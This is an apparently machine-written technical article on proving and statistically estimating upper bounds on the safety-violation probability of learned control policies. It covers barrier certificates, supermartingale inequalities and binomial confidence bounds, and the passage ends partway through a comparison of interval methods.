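# Proved safety bounds and bounds from observed violations for learned control policies

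## The quantity being bounded and the kinds of evidence

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps the observed state of a system to a control action. For example, it may map camera images to a steering angle, or joint positions to motor commands. Engineers train such policies on demonstrations or by trial and error, but neither method guarantees that a car will stay in its lane or that a robot arm will keep clear of a person's hand. Before deployment, they want an upper limit on the probability that the policy breaks a stated safety rule. They can prove a limit using a mathematical model of the system, which needs no test runs, or they can run the policy many times, count the violations, and infer a limit from the count. Both methods yield a number between 0 and 1, but two such numbers may limit different things and so may not be comparable.

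### A small control task

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, work through a task simple enough to serve as an example here. A point moves on a plane, and at each time step its position $x_k$ changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.1\,u_k + w_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the control action and $w_k$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The factor 1.05 makes the system unstable, since without control the point's distance from the origin tends to grow by 5% a step. The point starts in a small square, with both coordinates between 0.4 and 0.5, and for 50 steps it must stay inside a larger square where both lie between −1 and 1. Mazouz and colleagues compute their controller by linear programming and do not train it, but the definitions below would be the same for a neural network in its place.

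The policy is the rule that picks $u_k$ from $x_k$. A rollout is one complete run of 50 steps from the starting state, and those 50 steps are the horizon, the period that a safety claim covers. A violation is a rollout in which the point leaves the large square at least once, so a rollout that leaves twice still counts as one violation. The label applies to whole rollouts because some safety rules cannot be checked from a single state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed.

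Robotics papers often use "failure" to mean something other than a safety violation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it by task completion, so a robot that stands still fails without endangering anyone. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. They worry that a useless policy could record no safety violations by ending every episode immediately. If the safety budget is zero, an upper bound on this combined failure rate is also an upper bound on the violation rate, though it may be loose.

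With those terms in place, the failure probability is

$$p = \Pr[\,x_k \text{ is unsafe for at least one } k \le H\,],$$

for a fixed policy, a fixed horizon $H$ and a fixed operating distribution. The operating distribution is the distribution of starting states, disturbances and surroundings that the policy meets in use. For the point on the plane it consists of a starting position and some noise. For a robot arm it is much harder to write down: Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, include the objects and tasks, the lighting, the table's texture and the position of everything on it. Retraining the network gives a new policy with a new $p$.

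### Which failure probability

Even under this definition, several quantities could be bounded, depending first on the choice of starting state. Write $p(x_0)$ for the failure probability of rollouts that begin exactly at $x_0$. Mazouz and colleagues define safety by the least favourable start in the small square, so their theorem bounds the maximum of $p(x_0)$. They then check it with 500 simulated rollouts from randomly drawn starts, but the violation rate in these rollouts estimates the average of $p(x_0)$. The average cannot exceed the maximum, so an upper bound on the maximum also bounds the average, but not the other way round. Suppose that rollouts from 1% of the starting square fail with probability 0.10 and all others with probability 0.001. The average is then about 0.002, a fiftieth of the maximum, and 500 random starts would produce no violations about 37% of the time.

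An operator with a large fleet and a well-understood pattern of use may reasonably care about the average, which Badithela and colleagues also choose as their target. The worst case matters more when someone can keep returning to the conditions where the policy does worst, by accident or on purpose.

Units cause as much confusion as starting states. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, study a four-legged robot walking down a narrow corridor, with a control step every 0.1 seconds in simulation. Their method caps the chance of leaving the corridor in any one step at $\delta$. Over $H$ steps this gives

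$$p \le 1-(1-\delta)^H.$$

They use $\delta = 0.1$ and $H = 20$, and $1 - 0.9^{20}$ is about 0.88. A per-step limit of 10% thus permits nearly nine unsafe runs in ten over two seconds of walking. (In their simulations the share of unsafe runs came out far lower.) An hour at the same pace has 36,000 steps, and the conversion becomes severe:

| Limit per step | Limit per 20-step rollout | Limit per hour |
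|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | practically 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | practically 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00020 | 0.30 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000020 | 0.035 |

The formula multiplies the chances of surviving each step, given survival so far, and requires each chance to be at least $1-\delta$. So the per-step limit has to hold at every safe state the robot might reach, including a position right beside the wall. Mestres and colleagues ensure this by requiring the condition at every safe state and assuming that the noise at each step is drawn independently from the same distribution.

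A per-step rate averaged from test logs does not meet that requirement. A robot that starts on the centre line rarely leaves the corridor in its first steps, so extending a rate measured there to an hour can understate the risk after the robot has drifted. An averaged rate can also overstate the risk. Ten unsafe steps in 1,000 rollouts of 20 steps give a rate of 0.0005 per step, or about 1% per rollout under the formula. If all ten occurred in the same rollout, the observed rate per rollout was 0.1%.

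A safety bound also needs a stated time horizon. Mestres and colleagues point out that under unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, so only a claim over a finite time can be informative. The proof and the simulations sometimes use different horizons. In a second task, controlling the temperature of three rooms, Mazouz and colleagues prove a bound for 50 steps but illustrate it with simulated runs of 100 steps.

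Evidence from rollouts also depends on where they take place. The simulations of Mazouz and colleagues use the same equation and noise as their proof, so agreement between the two helps check the algebra and the code, but not whether a physical machine obeys the equation. Mestres and colleagues also tested a robot on a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates, where one version of their controller succeeded in four-fifths of the rollouts. The ramp is a different operating distribution from the simulated corridor, so we should not expect the results to match.

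Simulators built to imitate a particular real setup still misestimate performance by a wide margin. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five robot-arm policies with identical weights in a simulator and on the physical arm. The simulator ranked the policies correctly but overestimated every policy's task-success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. Errors in task success do not translate directly into errors in safety violations, but an error of even 9 points would be too large to support a claim that $p$ is below 1%. Badithela and colleagues conclude that simulation results alone cannot support rigorous statistical inference about the real world, and use paired real trials to correct the bias.

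### Two kinds of evidence

A proved bound has the form "if the model holds, $p$ is at most $b$". For the point in the square, Mazouz and colleagues prove a bound of $b = 0.02$ over 50 steps from the worst start. The proof doesn't count violations but uses a certificate, a function of the state whose checked properties imply the bound. The bound has no confidence level because it is a theorem within the model. The only doubt is whether the model holds, which requires the noise to be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 1.05 to be the right factor.

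A test-based bound has the form "given $k$ violations in $n$ rollouts, $p$ is at most $u$", with a confidence level or a posterior probability attached. GS and colleagues build theirs for a buyer who cannot inspect a vendor's policy. The buyer feeds the policy observations and receives actions, drawing a new starting state and new noise for each rollout, then calculates an upper limit on $p$ from the number of violations, without using any equations for the system.

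Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, do much the same for robot policies trained on human demonstrations. They stress that their bounds require no knowledge of the physics, the hardware or the training data. The rollouts must, however, be independent and identically distributed, meaning that one outcome must not influence another and conditions must not shift between runs. They therefore advise testers to fix the number of rollouts and the rule for drawing starting conditions before the first run. Continuing to test until enough runs have gone well breaks the assumption, as does testing through a sunset while the light on the scene changes.

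### Confidence and posterior probability

The percentage attached to a test-based bound is a separate probability from $p$. In "$p$ is at most 0.05, with 90% confidence", the 0.05 limits how often the policy breaks the rule, and the 90% describes how reliable the inference is. GS and colleagues use the threshold on $p$ to express how much risk the deployer will accept, and the confidence level to express the uncertainty from a finite sample.

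A confidence level describes the procedure used to compute a bound. Suppose a thousand laboratories each run 500 rollouts of the same policy and compute a 95% upper bound on $p$. The true $p$ is the same for all of them, but their counts differ by chance, so their bounds differ too. On average, at least 950 of the bounds will be at or above $p$. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) credits this construction to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who insisted that the 95% describes a long sequence of intervals and not any single one. If one laboratory computes $u = 0.006$, that bound is either right or wrong, and 95% is not the probability that it is right. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misunderstanding in every population studied, including people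 with long experience.

A posterior statement does assign a probability to the claim about $p$. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$ before the test, and updates it on the observed counts to get the posterior. From the posterior, the analyst can conclude that this policy's $p$ lies below 0.006 with probability 95%. This conclusion depends on the prior, so *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* recommends interpreting such an interval in light of the prior behind it. A common choice in robot learning, used in *Memory Without Curation* (2026), is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test.

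Testers compute both confidence bounds and Bayesian bounds after seeing the data, whereas a proof comes before any test. In statistics, only the Bayesian bound is called "posterior", because a confidence bound starts from no prior and produces no distribution over $p$. The two bounds may be nearly equal. After 500 rollouts without a violation, the usual 95% confidence bound is 0.00597 and the 95% posterior bound under a uniform prior is 0.00596.

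### When the count is zero

Mazouz and colleagues saw no violations in 500 simulated rollouts of the point in the square, but this does not support their description of the system as "100% safe". If the failure probability is $p$, $n$ independent rollouts all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 500$, that is 61% when $p$ is 0.001 and 8% when $p$ is 0.005, so a policy that fails once in a thousand runs would probably pass all 500, and it would not be very surprising if one that fails five times as often did too. *REIN* (2026) uses the same expression for answers sampled from a language model, where a batch with no correct answers does not show that the chance of a correct answer is zero.

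Small tests are consistent with a much wider range of failure rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) runs ten trials per task and gives a 95% interval of 0.72 to 1 for the success rate when all ten succeed, so a failure rate of 28% is still consistent with a perfect score. Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies on fewer than 50 rollouts. Surgeons have faced the same problem with complications that have not happened yet, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they consider the range from zero to an upper limit instead of assuming the risk is zero.

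An observed violation rate is not an upper bound on the true rate, even when it is above zero. Mazouz and colleagues also ran a harder version of the task with a small obstacle inside the square, and 6 of 500 rollouts hit it. The observed rate is 0.012, but the 95% confidence bound it supports is about 0.024. Their proved bound for the same version is higher, at 0.04, but it covers the worst starting state, while the tested figure covers only the average.

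## How a bound is proved from a model of the system

Mazouz and colleagues proved the bound of 0.04 for the square with an obstacle using a stochastic barrier certificate, a function $B$ that gives every state a danger score. The score is low where rollouts start and at least 1 wherever the state is unsafe. If the score rises only slowly on average under the policy, it can reach 1 in only a small fraction of rollouts.

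### The certificate and the argument

The function has to satisfy four conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every state $x$
- $B(x) \ge 1$ for every unsafe state
- $B(x) \le \eta$ for every starting state
- $\mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \le B(x_k) + \beta$ whenever $x_k$ is safe

Only the last condition involves the policy. The next state depends on the policy's action and on the noise, so the expectation averages over the noise with the policy held fixed.

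To bound the failure probability over $N$ steps, add to the score an allowance for the rises still to come:

$$W_k = B(x_k) + \beta(N-k).$$

At each step the allowance shrinks by $\beta$ while the score rises by at most $\beta$ in expectation, so

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{k+1} \mid x_k] \le B(x_k) + \beta + \beta(N-k-1) = W_k.$$

A random sequence like this, whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, is a supermartingale. Now stop each rollout at its first violation, or after $N$ steps if it has none. The average of $W$ at the stopping point is no higher than its value at the start, which is at most $\eta + \beta N$. In a rollout with a violation, $W$ is at least 1 when the rollout stops, and in every other rollout it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least $p$, and so

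$$p \le \eta + \beta N.$$

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at $W_0$, the probability that it ever reaches a level $a$ is at most $W_0/a$. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the full proof and the safety argument in slightly different notation.

One coordinate of the point in the square is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the policy is $u_k = -5.5x_k$. The system becomes $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, starting no further out than 0.5 and unsafe from 1 outwards. Try $B(x) = x^2$. It is never negative, it is at least 1 on the unsafe states, and it is at most 0.25 at the start. The noise has variance 0.01, so the expected next value is $0.25x^2 + 0.01$, a rise of at most 0.01. Over 50 steps the bound is $0.25 + 50 \times 0.01 = 0.75$, which is useless in practice. Higher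 powers of $x$ meet the same four conditions with smaller constants:

| Certificate | $\eta$ | $\beta$ | Bound over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| $x^4$ | 0.063 | 0.00036 | 0.081 |
| $x^6$ | 0.016 | 0.000034 | 0.017 |

The true failure probability is below one in a trillion, because even from 0.5, the noise would have to reach 7.5 standard deviations to move the point to 1 in a single step. All three bounds are therefore correct but very loose. Much of the research on proved bounds is about finding a better $B$.

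### What a longer horizon costs

The term $\beta N$ grows with every step. With $\eta = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.00022$, the bound is 0.041 at 50 steps, about what Mazouz and colleagues proved for the square with an obstacle. If nobody recomputes the certificate, the bound reaches 1 near 4,400 steps and is vacuous after that. At ten control steps a second, that takes a little over seven minutes.

An engineer who knows that the task will last longer can search again for a certificate with a smaller $\beta$, usually at the price of a larger $\eta$. Another remedy is to prove something stronger about each step. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review a theorem that covers certificates whose allowed rise shrinks as the danger grows. If the expected rise is at most $\beta(1 - B(x_k))$, the bound becomes

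$$p \le 1 - (1-\eta)(1-\beta)^N,$$

which approaches 1 without reaching it. With the same two constants the formulas compare as follows:

| Steps | Rise of at most $\beta$ | Rise of at most $\beta(1-B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 4,000 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 4,410 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.63 |

The difference is negligible for short tasks. For long tasks, the bounds in the second column are still too high to justify deployment, though they do rule out higher values.

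### Certificates for neural policies

Many robot tasks end when the robot reaches a goal. For these tasks, the bound need not grow with $N$ if the score falls in expectation at every step until the goal, because it then needs no allowance for future rises. Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues built on this idea in 2023 with the reach-avoid supermartingale. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) defines it, for a required success probability $\rho$, as a nonnegative function $V$ that is at most 1 on starting states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ on unsafe states. At every state outside the goal where $V$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, its expected next value must be lower than its current value by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

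By Ville's inequality, the probability that the nonnegative supermartingale rises from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$ is at most $1-\rho$. Because the supermartingale also falls by $\varepsilon$ on average at each step and cannot go below zero, the system must eventually reach either the goal or the threshold. It therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least $\rho$, however long that takes. The guarantee covers only the time up to the first arrival, so a robot could still enter the goal and later hit a wall.

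Nobody can write down a suitable $V$ by hand for a neural policy, so Badings and colleagues make $V$ a second neural network and train it in a loop. They first train the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm). A learner program then trains $V$ to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. A verifier program checks whether the conditions hold at every state, and any states where they fail become new training examples for the learner. The loop ends when the verifier finds no such states.

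The learner adjusts both the policy and the certificate, so the bound applies to the final policy and may not hold for the initial one. If the loop never ends, it gives no bound. This does not show that the policy is unsafe, since the search may have missed a certificate that exists.

### Checking infinitely many states

The verifier cannot visit every state, because there are infinitely many. It lays a grid over the state space and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. A Lipschitz constant of a function is a limit on how fast its output can change: if the input moves by a distance $\tau$, the output moves by at most $L\tau$. Write $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ for the constants of the certificate, the policy and the equation of motion. Two states within $\tau$ of each other lead to actions within $L_\pi\tau$, to next states within $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and to certificate values within $K\tau$,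 where

$$K = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1).$$

At each grid point, the verifier therefore checks that the expected next value of $V$ is more than $K\tau$ below the lowest value of $V$ in the surrounding cell. If the condition holds with this margin at the grid point, it holds everywhere in the cell. To bound the expectation, the verifier also divides the noise into cells and assumes the worst value in each. This step requires bounded noise, so the Gaussian noise in the example of the point in the square would first have to be truncated.

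The check takes a lot of computation when the required success probability $\rho$ is high. $V$ must rise from at most 1 at a starting state to at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at an unsafe one. If the two states are one unit apart, $L_V$ must be at least $1/(1-\rho) - 1$, or about a million for $\rho = 0.999999$. A large $L_V$ makes $K$ large, and a large $K$ requires a very fine grid.

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the network to output the logarithm of the certificate. The output then needs to rise only from 0 to $\log(1/(1-\rho))$, which is 13.8 for the same $\rho$. The decrease condition becomes $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp V(x_{k+1})] \le V(x_k) - \varepsilon$. This is somewhat harder to satisfy than a plain expected decrease, but the benefit of the lower slope is far larger. In one of their examples, with $\rho = 0.9999$, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser along each axis, which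 means 3,600 times fewer cells in two dimensions and about 13 million times fewer in four.

Badings and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz constants. Computing the smallest valid constant of a neural network is intractable, so earlier verifiers multiplied together a constant for each layer, which assumes that each layer stretches its input most in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Badings and colleagues instead weight each neuron by how much it can affect the output, and combine this with a known refinement for common activation functions. On a small example network, the old method gives 10 and theirs gives 4, which happens to be the smallest valid constant. Their calculation takes 0.2 seconds, while a competing solver usually needed over 100 seconds to find a better constant for the networks in their experiments. Speed matters because the verifier needs new constants on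 every pass.

### What the loop has proved

Badings and colleagues ran the method on small control problems, with policy and certificate networks of three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. They repeated each problem with ten random seeds, with a limit of 30 minutes per run for the two- and three-dimensional problems. These are the strongest bounds they report for each, written as limits on the probability of failing to reach the goal safely:

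| Problem | State dimensions | Bound on failure | Average time | Seeds without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.000001 | 42 s | 0 of 10 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.000001 | 175 s | 1 of 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.000001 | 137 s | 0 of 10 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.000001 | 137 s | 0 of 10 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.000001 | 454 s | 0 of 10 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.0001 | 400 s | 1 of 10 |
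| Four-dimensional test | 4 | 0.0001 | within 90 min | 5 of 10 |

With logarithmic certificates, proving a stronger bound takes little extra time. On the simple linear system, a bound of 0.2 took 47 seconds to prove and a bound of one in a million took 42. The paper's reimplementation of the earlier method needed almost 12 minutes to prove a bound of 0.001 on that system and could not prove 0.0001. It proved only 0.2 on the pendulum and could not prove any bound on the harder layout.

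The PPO training penalized large Lipschitz constants, which prepared these policies for the check, so Badings and colleagues also tried policies from four other algorithms without the penalty. Most of the combinations still led to a proof at one in a million, but the proof often failed for the pendulum under one of the two learner settings tested, and no single setting worked on every problem. Longer initial training tended to make the proof slower. The jump from three dimensions to four is more worrying than either result, because half the seeds failed in four dimensions even with three times as long to run.

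### Where the slack comes from

The exact failure probability satisfies a simple recursion. Let $v_k(x)$ be the probability of a violation between step $k$ and step $N$ when the state at step $k$ is $x$. If $x$ is unsafe, $v_k(x)$ is 1. If $x$ is safe, $v_k(x)$ is 0 when $k = N$, and otherwise it is the expected value of $v_{k+1}$ at the next state. Working backwards from step $N$ gives $v_0$, the failure probability from each starting state. This method, dynamic programming, is exact in principle but takes too much computation when the state has more than a few dimensions.

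Chen and colleagues show that a barrier certificate gives an upper bound on this recursion, with $B(x) + \beta(N-k)$ at least $v_k(x)$ at every step $k$. If the two were equal, Ville's inequality would give $v_0$ exactly. The looseness of the bound therefore depends on how closely the certificate can match the true risk.

One obstacle is that the bound $B(x) + \beta(N-k)$ has a fixed shape. It falls by $\beta$ at every state with each step, whereas the true risk changes by different amounts at different states as the deadline nears. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) allows a different function and a separate error allowance at each step, and derives tighter bounds than a single function gives. The search is larger, because it must find a function for every step of the horizon.

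Chen and colleagues trace another part of the slack to how the usual proof handles unsafe states. Once a violation has happened, the risk is 1 whatever happens next, but the proof still requires its estimate to stay at or above 1 on those states at every stage. This limits how much a certificate's rapid decrease can lower the bound. In the one-dimensional example, the expected next value of $x^2$ is $0.25x^2 + 0.01$, but the usual theorem replaces this with $0.99x^2 + 0.01$. The resulting bound over 50 steps is 0.55, which is better than 0.75 but still loose for a score that falls to about a quarter of its value each step. Chen and colleagues propose conditions that relax this requirement and prove that the new conditions are strictly less conservative.

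The family of functions that a program searches usually matters more. Engineers often search among polynomials of a fixed degree, because sum-of-squares programming turns that search into a convex optimization problem. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) gives an example in which the state halves at every step, with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. The state starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. With polynomials of degree three, the best provable safety probability is 0.006. Degree six raises it to 0.108 and degree ten to 0.389.

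Yet the system is almost perfectly safe. From 2.3, the first step lands near 1.15, well past the unsafe interval, and landing in that interval would take noise of nine standard deviations. This is hard to describe with a single polynomial, which must be low on the starting interval and high on an unsafe interval 0.1 away. Oumer and colleagues get better bounds by combining several simple polynomials, with a rule for passing from one to the next.

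Grids and Lipschitz constants make the verifier reject some valid certificates, though they do not change the formula for the bound. The margin $K\tau$ is computed from the steepest slope that the certificate might have anywhere, even in cells where the certificate is nearly flat. A policy that makes slow but steady progress towards its goal can therefore fail the check at every grid size that is feasible to compute. The verifier then times out, or the engineer settles for a lower $\rho$.

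### Ville's inequality against Freedman's

Ville's inequality uses only the average change in the score. If the noise is also limited in size and variance, an inequality that the statistician David Freedman published in 1975 can give much smaller bounds. Cosner and colleagues apply it to a safety margin $h(x)$, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Suppose the margin falls in expectation by at most $c$ per step and can never exceed $M$. Ville's inequality then gives

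$$p \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0) - cN}{M}.$$

This is the earlier bound in other symbols, with $B = 1 - h/M$.

Freedman's inequality does not need the ceiling $M$. In its place it needs a limit $d$ on how far the margin can fall below its expected value in one step, and a limit $\sigma^2$ on the variance of each step. With $r = (h(x_0) - cN)/d$ and $s = \sigma^2 N/d^2$, where $r$ must not be negative, the bound is

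$$p \le \left(\frac{s}{r+s}\right)^{r+s} e^{\,r}.$$

For a numerical comparison, let the margin start at 5 with a ceiling of 10, let its expected value never fall, and let no step drop it more than 1 below expectation. Over 100 steps:

| Standard deviation per step | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Ville's bound ignores the variance, so it is the same in every row. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight under two conditions. The first is that $\sigma^2 N$ is no more than $d$ times the starting margin (less the expected loss $cN$), and the second is that this margin is at least about $2.6d$ below the ceiling. The first condition holds here up to a standard deviation of 0.22, but Freedman's bound can still be tighter at much larger standard deviations, as the third row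 shows.

Another problem with Ville's bound is that it rises with the ceiling on $h$. For example, $h$ might be the distance to an obstacle, and the robot might move to a hall where that distance can reach 100 instead of 10. If the robot is no closer to the obstacle and the noise is the same, Freedman's bound does not change, but Ville's bound rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

Freedman's proof uses an argument like Ville's. It builds an exponential of the process, shows that this is a nonnegative supermartingale, and bounds the chance that it ever gets large. A certificate that grows exponentially towards the unsafe states can therefore give much of the same improvement with Ville's inequality alone. Ville's inequality gives weak bounds in the table largely because it is applied to a score that is linear in the distance.

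The extra assumptions rule out some common models. With Gaussian noise, no finite $d$ exists for the point in the square, because the noise has no largest value and can push the margin any distance below its expectation. If the noise is bounded, with each disturbance having length at most $D$, and the margin changes no faster than the state does, then $d = 2D$ and $\sigma^2 = D^2$ are always valid. The bound also holds for a different noise distribution if the new noise satisfies the same two limits and the expected margin still falls no faster than assumed.

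Cosner and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated two-legged robot walking past a circular obstacle. The model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a fixed height, and the controller chooses where to put the next foot. At each step, it picks the foothold nearest to the planned one among those that keep the expected margin, the distance to the obstacle, above a set fraction of its current value. This distance has no upper limit, so the theorem based on Ville's inequality does not apply. The team ran 5,000 trials at three steps a second and plotted the share of unsafe trials beside the bound for different noise levels and controller settings.

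Their formulas for this robot are $d = \tfrac{5}{3}D$ and $\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}D^2$. If the robot starts half a metre from the obstacle, meets disturbances of up to 3 centimetres, and never lets its expected distance shrink, the bound over 30 steps, or ten seconds, is about 0.002. A worst-case analysis, which assumes that every disturbance pushes the robot as far as possible towards the obstacle, could guarantee safety for only the first ten steps.

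In a simpler one-dimensional test with three noise distributions, Cosner and colleagues found that the bound was still conservative compared with the failure rates in 1,000 simulated runs, but much less conservative than the worst-case analysis.

### When a certificate must exist

Every condition so far is sufficient, meaning that a function that meets it proves the bound. Whether a condition is also necessary affects how to interpret a failed search. If it is necessary, some function meets it whenever the claim is true, so failure to prove a true claim must come from the choice of function family or from the search itself. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the main conditions for reaching a goal safely with no time limit. It concludes that none is necessary in general, though some become necessary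 under extra assumptions.

Reach-avoid supermartingales are among the conditions with no such result. They also assume a region that the system cannot leave regardless of the noise, and many systems have no such region. Another older method uses one function to prove safety and a second to prove progress towards the goal. It requires a positive probability that the system stays safe forever, even after reaching the goal. Gaussian noise makes that probability zero for any bounded safe set, so the method fails even on systems that reliably reach the goal before leaving the safe set.

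Two newer conditions do better. One of them uses a function $h$ that acts as a cautious estimate of the chance of success. It is at least $\rho$ on starting states, at most 1 on the goal and at most 0 on unsafe states, and it is bounded on the safe set. On safe states outside the goal it satisfies

$$h(x_k) \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k]$$

for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Where the estimate is positive it must therefore grow on average, and since it is bounded the rollout cannot drift forever. If there is a single starting state and its true success probability is strictly above $\rho$, a suitable $h$ and $\lambda$ always exist. The other condition replaces $\lambda$ with a second bounded function and is necessary under the same assumptions. For the version with $\lambda$, Cao and colleagues leave open whether one function can always serve a whole set of starting states.

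Their experiments show that a search can fail to find a certificate even when one exists. On two of their four test systems, a search over small neural networks found no certificate under any condition they tried, though an optimizer found polynomial certificates within seconds. On a third system, with a required success probability of 0.8 and the smallest networks, the search succeeded with both newer conditions but failed with reach-avoid supermartingales. The difference disappeared with slightly larger networks. All four systems had two-dimensional states and the search stopped after ten rounds, so the comparison may not hold for larger problems.

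Reinforcement learning may offer a better starting point for the search for a certificate, because many of its algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that meets its specification with probability 1 contains a valid certificate. Abate, Contro and colleagues tested this on grid worlds with finitely many states. The theorem does not cover policies that fail occasionally, which are the ones that need a numerical bound on $p$.

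### How large a system the proofs can handle

A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions, 100 million in four and 10 billion in five. Verifiers that refine only the difficult cells need far fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) fully proves learned certificates for continuous-time systems in up to five dimensions, the most of any method discussed here, and reports that this is about the method's practical limit. The method computes the worst possible violation of each condition in every cell and trains the network to reduce the total, rather than alternating between a learner and a verifier. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is proved. The same procedure can train a controller alongside the certificate.

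For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at randomly sampled states instead of grid points. This works in at least ten dimensions but gives a weaker guarantee. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a small part of the state space, which the method does not locate.

The two-legged robot of Cosner and colleagues has a six-dimensional state, one dimension more than the largest fully proved neural certificate covers, but its bound needed no grid. Its designers wrote the margin by hand, and the controller enforces the required condition whenever it chooses a foothold. The limit on dimension therefore comes from having to find a certificate for an arbitrary network and check it over the whole state space. A policy that steers from camera images takes thousands of pixel values as input, far too many for these methods unless the model can replace the image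 with a few quantities, such as the vehicle's position and heading.

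## Confidence bounds from counted violations

Counting violations gives a bound even for policies far too large to certify. Vincent and colleagues point out that neither the confidence level nor the tightness of the bound depends on the number of dimensions in the robot's state or observations, so a policy that steers from camera images needs no more rollouts than one with two inputs.

### Inverting the binomial distribution

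Suppose that $n$ independent rollouts contain $k$ violations. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer is

$$\Pr[K \le k] = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The probability of a count as low as the observed one, or lower, shrinks as $p$ grows. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson used this fact to construct an upper bound $u$, the value of $p$ at which that probability has fallen to $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the error allowance, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The bound falls below the true $p$ only when the observed count or a lower one has a probability below $\alpha$ under the true $p$. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of test campaigns produce such a count.

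Software usually computes the same number as a quantile of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$u = \mathrm{Beta}_{1-\alpha}(k+1,\; n-k).$$

With no violations, the sum has a single term. Solving $(1-u)^n = \alpha$ gives

$$u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 2.996, so the upper bound on the violation probability after $n$ rollouts without a violation is about $3/n$. For 100 such rollouts, the exact bound is 2.95%. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

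With two violations in 100 rollouts, the bound is 6.2%. At $p = 0.0616$, the chances of zero, one and two violations are about 0.002, 0.011 and 0.037, which add up to 0.05. The bound is about three times the observed rate of 2%.

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole error allowance applies to the risk of understating $p$. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval by default, with 2.5% on each side. For 100 clean rollouts, the upper end of that interval is 3.6%, so a reported bound should be labeled as one-sided or two-sided.

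### Hoeffding's bound and the normal approximation

Two other formulas are common in the literature. Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

$$u = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

and the normal approximation, or Wald interval, adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the observed rate for a one-sided 95% bound. For 100 rollouts the three methods give:

| Violations in 100 | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
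|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 17.2% | 8.6% |

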